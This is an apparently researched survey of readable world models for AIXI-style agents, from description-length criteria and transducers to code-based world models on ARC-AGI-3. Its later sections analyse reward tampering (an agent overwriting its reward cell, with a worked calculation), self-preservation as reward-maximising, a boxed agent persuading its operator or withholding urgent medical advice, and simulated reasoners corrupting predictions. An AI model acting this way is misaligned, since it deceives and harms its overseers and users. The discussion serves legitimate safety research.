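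The lengths of an object's shortest descriptions in two universal languages differ by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter. This bound is useful for objects much longer than the interpreter, but a model that a person could read is usually much shorter. Suppose the interpreter takes 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits. A model of 300 bits in one language could then take up to 80,300 bits in the other. A rival model of 400 bits in the first language might be far shorter than the first model in the second language without violating the bound.

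The literature on short strings treats dependence on the choice of universal machine as a serious problem. According to *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014), different universal machines can rank short strings in different orders. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any sequence, there is a machine on which that sequence has the lowest possible complexity. So someone can design a language that makes their favourite world model the shortest.

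Even a constant of a few bits can matter. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct the dogmatic prior described earlier, under which AIXI keeps to a fixed behaviour because it expects to lose all reward if it deviates. This threat works as long as the behaviour's expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays above a threshold $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, programs from the original language need at most 10 extra bits in the new one. The threat takes only about one bit there, so it would appear in a very short model that a person could easily read and understand, even though the model would be false.

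Nobody has found a programming language natural enough to settle the choice. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who weighted universal machines by how easily they can simulate one another and looked for weights that remain stable, but no such weights exist. Another idea is to accept only languages that short programs can translate to and from a reference language, but someone still has to choose the reference.

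### A short text can be hard to follow

Even in a familiar language, the shortest version is often not the clearest. A model of tic-tac-toe needs a rule for recognising a win. One option is to list the eight winning lines. Another is to number the squares like this:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

A player has won if any three of their numbers add up to 15. This rule takes less code than the list and is correct for every position. But the code doesn't refer to lines, so a reader has to work out that the combinations adding up to 15 are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals.

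The shortest program would be even harder to understand. If its text had a noticeable pattern, someone could use the pattern to shorten it, so the text looks much like a series of coin flips. Ordinary code is readable partly because it has descriptive names, consistent layout and intermediate results, which compression removes.

### A short law can need a long computation

A reader also has to work out what the model predicts. The rules of the Game of Life fit into one sentence and determine everything that happens on the grid. But working out from the rules alone whether a particular cell will be live after 1,000 generations takes about 1.3 billion updates, because the reader has to work through every cell that could affect it.

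People who study the game use shortcuts. For example, a glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four generations, so a glider alone on the grid will be 250 cells further along its diagonal after 1,000 generations. This shortcut follows from the rules, so adding it to the model makes the model longer without changing any prediction. If we chose models only by length, we would leave the shortcut out, even though it is very useful to a reader.

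*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a measure that gives such facts value. Like MML, it uses a two-part description of the data, but the model must run within a time limit. The information in the best such model is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Whatever the model cannot predict counts as random for an observer with that much computing time.

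With unlimited time, an observer can simulate the Game of Life from its rules. An observer with little time does better by learning what kinds of objects appear and how they behave, which makes its model larger. Similarly, the program AlphaZero taught itself board games from short rules and a short learning algorithm, but its trained network is large. Sometimes a limited observer can learn nothing. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but its output looks like coin flips to anyone who has limited time and doesn't know the secret starting value.

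So the best model for a reader with limited time may be much longer than the shortest one. But extra length does not by itself make a model readable. AlphaZero's network, for example, is large and still hard to read.

### Different worlds behind the same percepts

Two models can make identical predictions and still work differently inside, so more experience cannot always help to choose between a readable model and an obscure one. Rosas and colleagues examined this for simulated worlds used to test AI agents. They define a world's interface as the probabilities of all percepts for every possible sequence of actions. An agent cannot tell apart two worlds with the same interface, so the designer can choose whichever is more convenient.

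They describe the inner workings of such a world as a transducer, which consists of:

- a set of actions and a set of percepts
- a set of memory states, with a probability of starting in each
- a rule $\kappa(y, s' \mid a, s)$ that gives the probability of percept $y$ and next state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$

With $n$ states, the rule amounts to an $n \times n$ table $T^{(y \mid a)}$ for each pair of action and percept. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of a whole sequence of percepts:

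$$p(y_0 \ldots y_t \mid a_0 \ldots a_t) = \mathbf{1}^{\mathsf{T}} \, T^{(y_t \mid a_t)} \cdots T^{(y_0 \mid a_0)} \, p$$

Here $p$ is the column of starting probabilities, and $\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf{T}}$ adds up the entries of the result. A person can read a transducer as a world that is always in one definite state and moves to the next with a certain probability.

A designer can shrink a transducer by merging states that behave identically, such as card orders with the same colours. To shrink it further, Rosas and colleagues allow the tables and the starting column to contain negative numbers, as long as the resulting percept probabilities are correct. They call the result a generalised transducer.

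For example, suppose a box contains two lamps. The agent can set them to any of the four combinations of on and off. It can also look at either lamp, but doing so resets both at random. An ordinary transducer needs four states, one for each combination, because any two combinations differ in at least one lamp, and looking at that lamp gives a different, certain result for each.

A generalised transducer needs only three states: "both off", "only left on" and "only right on". It represents two lit lamps by giving "only left on" and "only right on" a weight of 1 each and "both off" a weight of −1. These weights add up to 1, and they correctly predict that a look at either lamp will find it on. But the −1 can't be the probability that both lamps are off, so nobody can simulate the box by drawing a state according to these weights.

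Rosas and colleagues also consider predictive models, whose states contain only information from the past. The smallest of these, the ε-transducer, groups together all histories that lead to the same predictions. For the lamps it has five states:

| Model of the box | States | Meaning of a state |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised transducer | 3 | No consistent meaning, since weights can be negative |
| Ordinary transducer | 4 | Which lamps are on |
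| ε-transducer | 5 | What the agent can know about the lamps |

All three produce exactly the same percepts. The ordinary transducer best suits a reader who wants to know what is in the box, and the ε-transducer best suits one who wants to know what an agent could learn about it.

### What the trade-off theorems cover

Rosas and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. Their theorems are about the number of memory states, measured by a transducer's canonical dimension. This is the number of states left after removing, one at a time, any state whose predictions are a weighted sum of the other remaining states' predictions. The four-state model of the lamps has a canonical dimension of 3, because the predictions for "both on" equal those for "only left on" plus those for "only right on" minus those for "both off".

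If the canonical dimension equals the number of states, no ordinary transducer with fewer states can produce the same interface. If the dimension is lower, a generalised transducer can always produce that interface with fewer states. Standard linear algebra can find the smaller generalised transducer, but Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for finding the smallest ordinary one. A designer who wants to save memory therefore has a practical reason to use a generalised transducer, even though it is less readable.

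The theorems don't cover program length, and a model with many states can have a very short program. The full model of the card deck has 6.2 billion states, but its program is easy to read and needs only a few lines to keep a list of cards and either shuffle it or move the first card to the end. A criterion based on length would be unlikely to reject this program, even though it uses far more states than necessary.

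The theorems also require the smaller model to reproduce every probability exactly, so they do not apply to a simple model that is slightly wrong. MML often selects such a model when data are limited.

Rosas and colleagues argue that negative weights make a model opaque, but they did not test this with readers, and the opacity depends partly on notation. One can also describe the three-state lamp model with two numbers, the probability that the agent would find the left lamp on if it looked there and the same probability for the right lamp. When both lamps are lit, the numbers are (1, 1), and after any look they become (½, ½). This description is clear and as compact as the one with negative weights, but it describes what the agent would see rather than what is in the box.

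Neural networks can learn compact models of this kind without being instructed to. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks to predict sequences from several random processes. Two of the processes would need infinitely many ordinary hidden states, but one of these needs only three dimensions if negative weights are allowed. The researchers used a simple linear map to recover the compact descriptions from the networks' internal activity. They then measured how closely the similarities between recovered states matched those that theory predicts. The $R^2$ was at least 0.99 for the compact descriptions, but between 0.36 and 0.56 for approximations with ordinary states on those two processes.

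An inspector who looked only for probabilities of ordinary states would have missed most of what these networks had learned. Researchers who knew what to look for could still read the compact form, but they had chosen the processes themselves. Someone inspecting an agent in an unfamiliar world would not have that advantage.

### What to add to a length criterion

One addition is a fixed vocabulary. A model's length depends on the language it is written in, and no language is neutral. This is a problem for prediction, but it lets a designer make models more readable by choosing a language whose basic terms people already understand. If the vocabulary includes "row", "column" and "diagonal", the rule for winning at tic-tac-toe is a single phrase, and the trick with the number 15 no longer shortens the description. But the vocabulary may lack a term for something important in the agent's world,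 and the model then has to describe it indirectly or leave it out.

A strong enough penalty on running time would help to keep shortcuts such as the fact about gliders in the model. Adding the base-2 logarithm of the number of computing steps to the model's length would probably be too weak. A calculation of 1.3 billion steps would add only 30 bits, about as much as four characters of text, so the selected model would probably still omit gliders. A firm limit of 1,000 steps per prediction would rule out the long calculation and make the shortcut worth its length. But the limit would restrict the computer's effort, which may differ greatly from the reader's.

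The criterion could also require named parts of limited size, as in modular induction. To close the loophole, the designer would have to use a language too weak to express an interpreter, but then the model couldn't express some regularities. The names would also need checking, since a function called "wall ahead" might respond to something other than walls.

A more direct approach is to test candidate models on people. Readers would receive a model and some new situations, then work out what the model predicts and why. The designer could then choose the shortest model that readers can use correctly within a few minutes. Such tests are too slow to run on every candidate during learning, but they could show which vocabulary, time limit and size of parts make models easier to understand.

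## Can world models be learned as logic or program code that people can read?

A context tree is easier to read if it branches on statements that people understand instead of raw bits. "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" (2011) proposed such an extension, in which each branching point tests a predicate, a true-or-false statement about the history, such as "there is a wall in the direction the agent just chose". The leaves still count zeros and ones, and context tree weighting (CTW) still computes the exact mixture of all the trees.

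An ordinary suffix tree is the special case where the predicates are "the last bit was 1", "the bit before it was 1" and so on. One good predicate can replace many of these. In Pac-Man, a suffix tree has to go through 26 bits to reach the walls in the previous observation, while a tree that starts with the wall predicate needs only one split. But the algorithm tests its predicates in a fixed order, so a useful one near the end of the list is as hard to reach as a distant bit.

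### An AIXI approximation built on logical statements

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* turned this idea into a working agent in 2022. The agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, still plans with ρUCT, but its world model predicts the next state and reward from the current state and the action. A state is the list of true-or-false values of the selected predicates.

People supply the building blocks. They write functions in higher-order logic, a formal language in which functions can take other functions as input, and a program strings these functions together into predicates. Here is one chain from an experiment on controlling an epidemic:

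1. Estimate the infection rate in a group of people from the latest tests.
2. Divide the possible rates into 32 equal ranges and find the number of the range that contains the estimate.
3. Write this number in binary and take one of its five bits.
4. Return "true" if the bit is 1.

Some predicates made this way are hard to understand. The first of the five bits shows whether the infection rate is at least 50%, but the last changes every three percentage points, so it means little without the other four.

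The epidemic experiment starts with 1,489 predicates. Of these, 693 concern how often the agent has recently chosen a certain action, 633 check whether its latest actions match a particular sequence, and 163 concern infection rates and rewards. Averaging over trees that use all of them would take too much computation, so the agent first selects the predicates that help to predict rewards:

1. For each possible reward, it labels every combination of state and action "yes" or "no", depending on whether the odds of that reward exceed a threshold. The threshold can be low for a rare reward, so the selection does not ignore rewards that are rare but important.
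2. It picks eight predicates at random, builds a flowchart that works out the label from them, and removes every test whose two branches lead to the same result. If the label is "yes" exactly when A and C are both true, for instance, the test for B disappears.
3. It repeats this for 500 random sets and keeps the predicates that survive in more than 90% of the flowcharts that included them.

This left between 23 and 34 predicates, depending on the experiment. A person can read a list that long, but even 23 predicates can combine into 8.4 million states.

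### What the logical agent could do

The designers first tried Φ-AIXI-CTW on four small games, with about 1,000 predicates for each. Some predicates were deliberately useless, such as "a random bit equals 1". In the game Jackpot, the agent can bet or pass. If the cycle number is a multiple of any number on a hidden list, a bet wins 1 with a probability of 70%. Otherwise, a bet loses 1 with a probability of 70%. Suffix trees cannot count cycles, but Φ-AIXI-CTW can learn this rule because its designers gave it predicates of the form "the number of cycles so far is a multiple of $j$". On all four games, it matched or beat two decision-tree learners that used the same predicates.

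The epidemic was much larger. It spread through a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 links between them, taken from real email contacts. In each cycle the agent saw a positive, negative or missing test for each person, so there were about $10^{540}$ possible observations. The agent could do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the people, or quarantine some share of them. It lost points for positive tests and interventions, and earned 2 points per person for ending the epidemic.

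With a weak vaccine, the agent used quarantine almost all the time, but with a strong one it mostly vaccinated and used quarantine only at certain moments. Neither decision-tree learner improved with experience. When the designers replaced their method for selecting predicates with a standard one, the agent's rewards fell during training. They think this was probably because the standard method picked no predicates about how fast infections were rising or falling.

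Φ-AIXI-CTW mistakenly kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, although further doses had no effect. The designers traced this to the vocabulary, because even the full set of 1,489 predicates did not contain enough information to isolate the effect of earlier doses. The selection also kept a few arbitrary action sequences that probably gave the agent little information, so a reader could not assume that every entry in the list mattered.

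A successor, *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023), lets the agent receive new candidate models while it is running. Each candidate is again a set of predicates and may only approximate the environment. If the predicates leave out something important, the predictions will be biased. The approach simplifies the agent's model by moving much of the complexity into the choice of predicates, which somebody still has to make.

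### Language models that write the world model as code

More recently, researchers have given this job to language models, which can write an environment model as ordinary program code. The result is an executable world model, which a person can read, run and edit. For example, a few lines of Python can state Pac-Man's rule about walls once for the whole maze:

```python
def step(position, action, walls):
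    target = position + MOVES[action]
    if target in walls:
        return position, -10   # hit a wall
    return target, -1          # ordinary move
```

Most agents of this kind work in a loop:

1. **Propose.** The language model writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
2. **Replay.** The system runs the program on the recorded actions and compares its predictions with what actually happened.
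3. **Repair.** The language model receives the errors and revises the program.
4. **Plan.** A planner tries out series of actions in the program and picks one that should reach the goal.
5. **Act.** The agent carries out the plan in the real environment, and any surprise starts another round of repair.

*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, TheoryCoder-2. Its first program is empty and predicts that nothing ever changes. The agent takes some random actions, collects the program's prediction errors and sends them to the language model GPT-4o along with the program. The language model also writes named predicates, such as "door unlocked", and abstract actions, such as "open door", with the conditions for using them. In one maze game it wrote the abstract action "moveontop", which it reused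 in two other games. People supply TheoryCoder-2 with only the goal and a few toy examples, whereas Φ-AIXI-CTW depends on people for its vocabulary.

Code can also describe continuous motion. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai, 2026) uses short experiments to determine the general form of the motion, for example whether a pushed block keeps sliding after contact ends, and then fits the constants to recorded data. Planning with its programs succeeded in 69.0% of attempts on four control tasks, 23.5 percentage points more than with the best earlier code-based method. For pushing a block, however, the rate was only 22%, and the same planner succeeded at least 90% of the time with the true physics engine. Bai notes that a program can predict single steps accurately and still lead to poor plans, because small errors add up and the program may have the wrong form of the motion.

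### How this resembles AIXI

Like AIXI, these agents use programs as hypotheses and test them against past observations. But AIXI considers every program at once, while a coding agent usually has only one or a few, with no posterior probabilities. When a program fails, the language model edits it, whereas AIXI shifts weight to other programs it had already included. The language model's training takes the place of the prior because it influences which programs the model writes, but nobody can state this influence as a formula.

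With only one deterministic program, the agent also cannot measure its uncertainty. It therefore has no reason to test the program, like the single-model agent that never tried action R.

### Does the agent play better with a program?

The clearest evidence on whether code helps comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player isn't told the rules, the goal or what the actions do. The score, relative human action efficiency, depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it uses compared with people new to the game. A score of 100 means the agent completed every level about as efficiently as these people, or more so.

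*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote its world model in Python, checked it against recorded observations and simplified it from time to time. The agent worked, but it was unclear which of these features helped. In July 2026, its developer separated them. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four variants, all based on OpenAI's coding agent Codex:

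- The text variant keeps a written description of the game.
- The executable variant must also maintain a program that simulates the game and a planner that uses it.
- The simplification variant adds regular prompts to simplify the program.
- The verification variant adds a fixed structure for the program, templates, and tools that replay the recorded actions.

In the verification variant, the replay tool starts from the first level and runs every recorded attempt through the program. After each action, all 4,096 cells of the predicted screen must match the recorded screen, except when the attempt has ended. A second tool checks that the planner can solve the completed levels inside the program. If the agent can't explain some visual detail, it can enter the detail by hand, but the tool then issues a warning.

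Rodionov tested each variant with two language models, gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5, at two settings for how long the model reasons, "high" and "xhigh". Each combination of variant, model and setting played the 25 public games once, for a total of 400 playthroughs. The table gives the average scores, with the number of unsolved levels out of 183 in brackets.

| Model and effort | Text | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
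|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4, high | 34.16 (85) | 33.54 (92) | 30.60 (88) | 39.16 (78) |
| gpt-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 (71) | 44.72 (73) | 53.10 (59) | 53.72 (45) |
| gpt-5.5, high | 58.85 (36) | 51.16 (53) | 58.35 (34) | 65.64 (22) |
| gpt-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 (17) | 69.70 (17) | 73.09 (14) | 74.78 (12) |

The choice of language model and its reasoning effort had the most consistent effect on the score. Averaged over the variants, it rose from 34 in the weakest setting to 73 in the strongest.

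Requiring a program did not reliably help. With gpt-5.5, the text variant beat the executable one at both effort settings, by 7.7 and 2.8 points. Rodionov suggests that maintaining a simulator took effort away from solving the game. The text variant could still write and run small pieces of code at any time, so the experiment tested the value of a permanent program, not of code in general.

Simplification raised the score by 3.4 to 8.4 points in three of the four settings and lowered it by 2.9 points in the weakest, where the agent may have been simplifying a model it had not yet worked out. The prompts told the agent to drop distinctions the evidence did not require, replace special cases with shared rules, and separate level details from the general mechanics. These instructions imitate minimum description length (MDL), but nothing measured the program's length or weighed it against the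 fit to the data. Rodionov calls the method a practical proxy, so the results don't show what a formal criterion would achieve.

The verification variant came first in every setting, beating the simplification variant by 0.6 to 8.6 points. It also cost the most, at 1.8 to 3.3 times the price-weighted token use of the text variant. Its advantage may not come from replay alone, since it also received the templates and the fixed structure, and no variant had verification without simplification.

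Each combination played each game only once, so luck could explain some of the differences. With gpt-5.5 at xhigh effort, the verification variant scored less than 5 on a game where the text and simplification variants scored more than 90. A single failure like this lowers the average over 25 games by at least 3.4 points, and half of the twelve differences between neighbouring columns in the table are smaller than that. The verification variant's first place in all four settings is still good evidence for it, because if all four variants were equally good, a particular one would come first every time only once in 256 times. The evidence for simplification is weaker, because a variant that made no difference would win at least three of four comparisons 31% of the time.

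### The newer model

Rodionov then ran the text and verification variants with a newer model, gpt-5.6-sol, after some changes to the software around them. One change added a prompt telling a struggling agent to look for evidence it had missed.

| Variant and effort | Score | Unsolved levels | Total actions | Cost (millions of weighted tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, xhigh | 92.34 | 5 | – | 32 |
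| Verification, xhigh | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Text, max | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Verification, max | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103 |

At the highest effort setting, the text variant completed all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135. Rodionov therefore answers the title's question "no", at least for this model and these games. Verification still gave a higher score and solved every level at the lower effort setting, but at about three times the cost.

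The games were public before gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.6-sol came out, so both models may have seen material about them in training. Rodionov hid the names of the games and the benchmark from the agents, but a model could still recognise a game from its screen. The study did not include the benchmark's private games, which would be a better test. Rodionov warns that the results may not hold in longer, noisier or less structured environments.

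These results weaken the case that pursuing performance also produces readable world models. As language models improve, a developer who cares only about the score has less reason to include a program. The program also may not explain what the agent does, because the language model chose the actions in all four variants. The verification variant had instructions to use its planner, but nothing forced it to.

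### Restoring some of the doubt

In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) built an agent that keeps a record of its uncertainty alongside its program. The agent has three descriptions of a game: plain-language notes on its guesses and open questions, a Python program that makes exact predictions, and a table that counts what each action has done to each type of object.

Suppose the agent has tried to move right ten times and the player moved six times and stayed put four times. The games are deterministic, so the mixed result suggests that the model is missing a condition. The system looks for a condition that separates the two outcomes, such as "there is a wall on the right". It then scores the uncertainty of each group as

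$$1 - \frac{s}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations in the group and $s$ is how many of them had the most common outcome. Without a wall, the player moved six times out of six, which gives 1 − 6/7 = 0.14. With a wall, the player stayed put four times out of four, which gives 0.20. The ten results taken together would score 0.45. The agent uses these scores to decide what to try next, so it has a reason to test its own model.

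With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, this agent scored 78.4 on the public games and completed 20 of the 25. Without the table of counts, it scored 58.2 and completed 12. In several games, the agent without the table repeated familiar actions and never discovered a mechanism it needed.

Courtis and colleagues also used one demanding game to test how the organisation of the code affects its accuracy, giving every version the same evidence. Programs in which each type of object had to contain its own rules made the worst predictions on new situations. Many effects involved several objects and didn't belong to any one of them. The best programs kept separate records for the objects but worked out their interactions together. Although it comes from a single game, this result suggests that forcing a model into small, separate parts to make it readable can make it less accurate.

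An agent that kept notes as well as code needed fewer actions and fewer rewrites early in the game than one that kept only code. The notes recorded the evidence for each idea and the explanations that the agent had given up. An inspector would probably want this information, which code alone leaves out.

### What replay misses

A program can pass every replay and still be wrong, most simply by memorising the recorded data. OPINE-World therefore rejects programs that refer to the file containing that data. It also uses a second language model to check for rules that apply to only one layout.

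A program can also miss a rule simply because the recorded data never include a case where the rule matters. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) used a simulated software project in which the number of bugs grows by the technical debt divided by four, rounded down. While the debt stays below 4, this rule adds no bugs, so a program that leaves it out makes no errors.

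When a language model with 7 billion parameters received the rules of this project in words, its program was right on every test. When it inferred them from a record of random actions, its program was right only 43% of the time. A 30-billion-parameter model given the same task wrote a program that reproduced about 90% of the record but was right on only a third of the tests. Schwoebel and colleagues conclude that the record did not contain enough information to infer the rules.

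Choosing better experiments helped more than using a larger model. Schwoebel and colleagues listed 108 possible versions of the rules and eliminated each one as soon as it made a wrong prediction. An agent that chose the actions most likely to separate the remaining versions found the right one after 11.2 actions on average. Random actions took 14.7 on average, and in two of five cases they never identified the right version. This is similar to how AIXI learns, but the list is short enough to check in full.

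Comparing several programs can also reveal their errors. In a test with 30 programs written for the same simulated worlds, the wrong predictions were exactly those that differed from the majority. The method would fail if most of the programs shared a mistake, for instance because the language models had misread the same ambiguous rule.

### How many rules fit into one program

Small language models have trouble writing code for complicated worlds even when they are given the rules in words. In the same study, published in September 2026, the 7-billion-parameter model had to write a single function for a world with several interacting rules. Its programs passed all tests with 4 rules, 53% of tests with 8, 25% with 12 and 15% with 16. The model didn't have to discover the rules, so its errors came from translating them into code.

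The drop beyond about eight rules applies to a small model that writes everything at once. Schwoebel and colleagues expect that larger models, or separate programs for separate rules, could handle more rules. Each program would also be shorter, but OPINE-World's results suggest that rules affecting several objects may be hard to divide.

### Nobody tested the readers

None of the experiments in this section measured whether people can understand the models. Rodionov states that the ablation involved no human participants and used only published statistics on human players. Courtis and colleagues came closest to measuring readability by counting how many lines and functions had to change when a game's rules changed. But a language model made those changes, so the counts reflect how easily it could maintain the code rather than how easily a person could follow it.

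Rodionov published the complete files from the playthroughs, including the written descriptions and the programs, so researchers already have the material for a test with people. They could give one group the written description of a game and another group the program for the same game, then ask both to predict what happens in situations the agent never encountered.

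## What could inspectors check in a readable world model, and what would they miss?

A person who can read and run an agent's world model can find out what the agent expects an action to do before it acts. Suppose a household robot plans to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner because it predicts a spotless floor. An inspector can run the model on that action and look at the whole predicted outcome instead of just the reward. If the outcome includes chlorine gas, the model is right, but the goal doesn't account for the danger. If it doesn't, the model is missing the reaction that produces the gas. These faults need different repairs, even though the robot would behave the same way with either.

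An inspector can also find a false belief before the agent acts on it. With a readable model of vaccination, for example, someone could have looked up the predicted effect of a third dose and corrected it before the epidemic agent Φ-AIXI-CTW wasted any third doses. This works only for mistakes that the inspector can recognise. Mistakes are hardest to recognise in rules that the agent's experience never tested, because a model can fit the whole record and still be wrong about them.

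### A goal that counts diamonds

AIXI and the MC-AIXI agent maximise a number that they receive from outside. With a readable model, a designer could define the goal over things in the model instead. A well-known thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, imagines an agent that should make as much diamond as possible. Its planner needs a function $D$ that takes a predicted state of the world and returns the amount of diamond in it. An agent with a mixture of models needs such a function for each model, and it chooses the plan

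$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_\nu w_\nu \, \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu \big[ D_\nu(s) \big]$$

where $w_\nu$ is the current weight of model $\nu$, $s$ is the state at the end of the plan, and $D_\nu$ finds the diamonds in that model's states.

This agent has no reason to fool its own sensors. If it tapes a photograph of diamonds over its camera, the predicted state contains a photograph and no extra diamonds, so $D$ stays the same. An agent whose reward depended on the camera image would gain from the photograph.

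Context trees cannot support such a goal because they predict only percepts and have no state that could represent a diamond behind a closed door.

### Finding the diamonds in the model

A designer has to write $D$, and diamonds may be hard to find in the model because the agent built it to predict percepts. Researchers use the term "ontology identification" for the task of locating familiar things in a learned model. The task is easy if the model is a list of atoms and bonds, since $D$ can count the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But if the agent learns more physics and switches to a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, no variable stands for carbon any more. The old $D$ then finds no diamonds in any state, so every plan looks equally good, and the designer has to rewrite $D$ to look for nuclei with six protons.

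A heavily compressed model could be harder to use. Silicon atoms form the same kind of lattice as the carbon atoms in diamond, so the shortest program might handle both materials with one routine. If $D$ responds to that routine, it counts silicon as diamond. A planner that searches for states with a high $D$ will then make silicon instead of diamond if silicon is easier to make.

One reply is to choose the language of the models so that "diamond" is a basic term, or to look for recognisable parts, as modular induction does. Another is to define the match by behaviour. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) does this for rewards, saying that a world model "models" a feature of the real world if the model's rewards have the same probabilities as the feature under every sequence of actions. By the same test, a variable counts diamonds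 if it matches the real number of diamonds whatever the agent does.

Applying this definition doesn't require understanding the program, but it does require trying every sequence of actions, which nobody can do. Cohen and colleagues use it only in proofs. They assume that the states of the real world form a well-defined set, and they say that making the idea mathematically precise would be an enormous project.

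Diamond at least has a chemical definition that an inspector can check. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, an essay by a specialist in the theory, calls it unrealistic to expect people to find a clean object labelled "human values" in an alien ontology. The essay expresses more hope about getting AI systems to expose their predictions.

### Does the reward come from the task or from the signal?

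An agent that maximises a reward signal doesn't need $D$, but its model must include a source for the reward, and experience can leave that source ambiguous. Suppose an operator judges each of the agent's answers and enters a reward, which the computer stores in a memory cell. The reward could be the number the operator enters in one model and the number in the cell in another.

| Situation | Reward in the operator model | Reward in the memory model |
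|---|---|---|
| Operator enters 1, cell contains 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Operator enters 0, cell contains 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operator enters 0, cell contains 1 | 0 | 1 |

As long as nobody tampers with the cell, both models predict every reward equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot change their relative weights. But the agent would plan differently under each. To get reward under the operator model, it has to satisfy the operator, while under the memory model it can overwrite the cell.

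Uncertainty about which of the two models is right can be enough to make the agent try tampering. Suppose each model has a weight of 1/2 and doing the task earns 0.9 per cycle under both. Overwriting the cell earns 1 per cycle under the memory model and 0 under the operator model. Over a single cycle, tampering has an expected reward of 0.5, compared with 0.9 for doing the task. Over ten cycles, an agent that tries tampering once and then continues with whatever works expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (9 × 0.9) = 9.05, compared with 9 for doing the task throughout. The tampering would succeed, because the agent receives whatever number is in the cell.

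*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 analysis by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne for the general conclusion that if an agent can preserve itself and tamper with its reward, doing both is the best strategy for maximising reward.

An inspector can check what a readable model predicts for the third row of the table before that case occurs. If two models predict different outcomes, the inspector has found an ambiguity that no record of normal operation would reveal. The inspector can then easily remove the memory model from a short list, but it is not easy to remove all its variants from a mixture over every program, so Cohen and colleagues tried to design a prior that leaves such models with less weight than their rivals.

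### BoMAI, an agent in a sealed room

Their agent is BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. Like AIXI, it needs far too much computation to run. Its design has four main features:

- **A sealed room.** The computer shares a room with a human operator, who reads its text output and types in observations and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and all remaining rewards in that episode are 0.
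- **A short horizon.** The agent maximises only the reward of the current episode.
- **A single model.** At the start of each episode, it selects the most probable world model and plans with it.
- **A human mentor.** In some episodes, a person chooses all the actions. This happens more often when the agent expects to learn more from it.

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of calling on the mentor falls towards zero. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models.

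The room and the short horizon are supposed to make power over the outside world useless to the agent. It cannot affect anything outside until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the rewards it cares about. This reasoning fails under the memory model, because the operator, persuaded by the agent, might leave the room and start a process that later changes the stored rewards.

To make this kind of model less probable, Cohen and colleagues limit the memory available during an episode. Each model is a Turing machine with two work tapes. One tape is unlimited, but the model can use it only between episodes. While predicting observations and rewards, the model has only $\ell$ cells of memory. Its prior weight is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, so each additional cell lowers the weight, and a smaller $\beta$ lowers it more.

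A model in which rewards depend only on the room can leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends, but one in which rewards depend on later tampering must compute what will happen outside before it outputs the reward, and must do so within the $\ell$ cells. Cohen and colleagues assume that this always takes more memory if the model is accurate enough. Given that assumption, they prove that with a severe enough penalty, the agent will very probably reach a point after which it never selects a model that rewards it for affecting the outside world.

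The evidence for the assumption is modest. Among the better-performing agents on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it doesn't test how much memory is needed to predict tampering. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen (2019) offered cash prizes for objections to an earlier draft. One commenter argued that a long-run guarantee doesn't need special treatment of memory, because a bad model loses weight whenever it leads the agent to expect something that doesn't happen, and so can mislead the agent only a finite number of times. Cohen replied that the design should become safe without requiring dangerous behaviour along the way.

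Another objection concerns the operator's judgement. The researcher Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI would still answer no, because a yes would make the operator leave and end the rewards. Its world model could be entirely correct about the illness, in which case an inspector who queried the model would get a better answer than the operator did.

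### Short programs that contain reasoners

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of the shortest accurate programs might predict well because they simulate intelligent beings with aims of their own. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in detail:

1. Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, so a program that simulates an entire universe can have a high weight if its rules are short.
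2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings evolve.
3. The beings realise that people elsewhere use Solomonoff's prior to make important decisions, and that a certain place in their own universe serves as the program's output.
4. They simulate the people's world and put correct predictions in that place, so their program keeps its weight.
5. When an important decision comes up, they change the prediction to suit their own aims.

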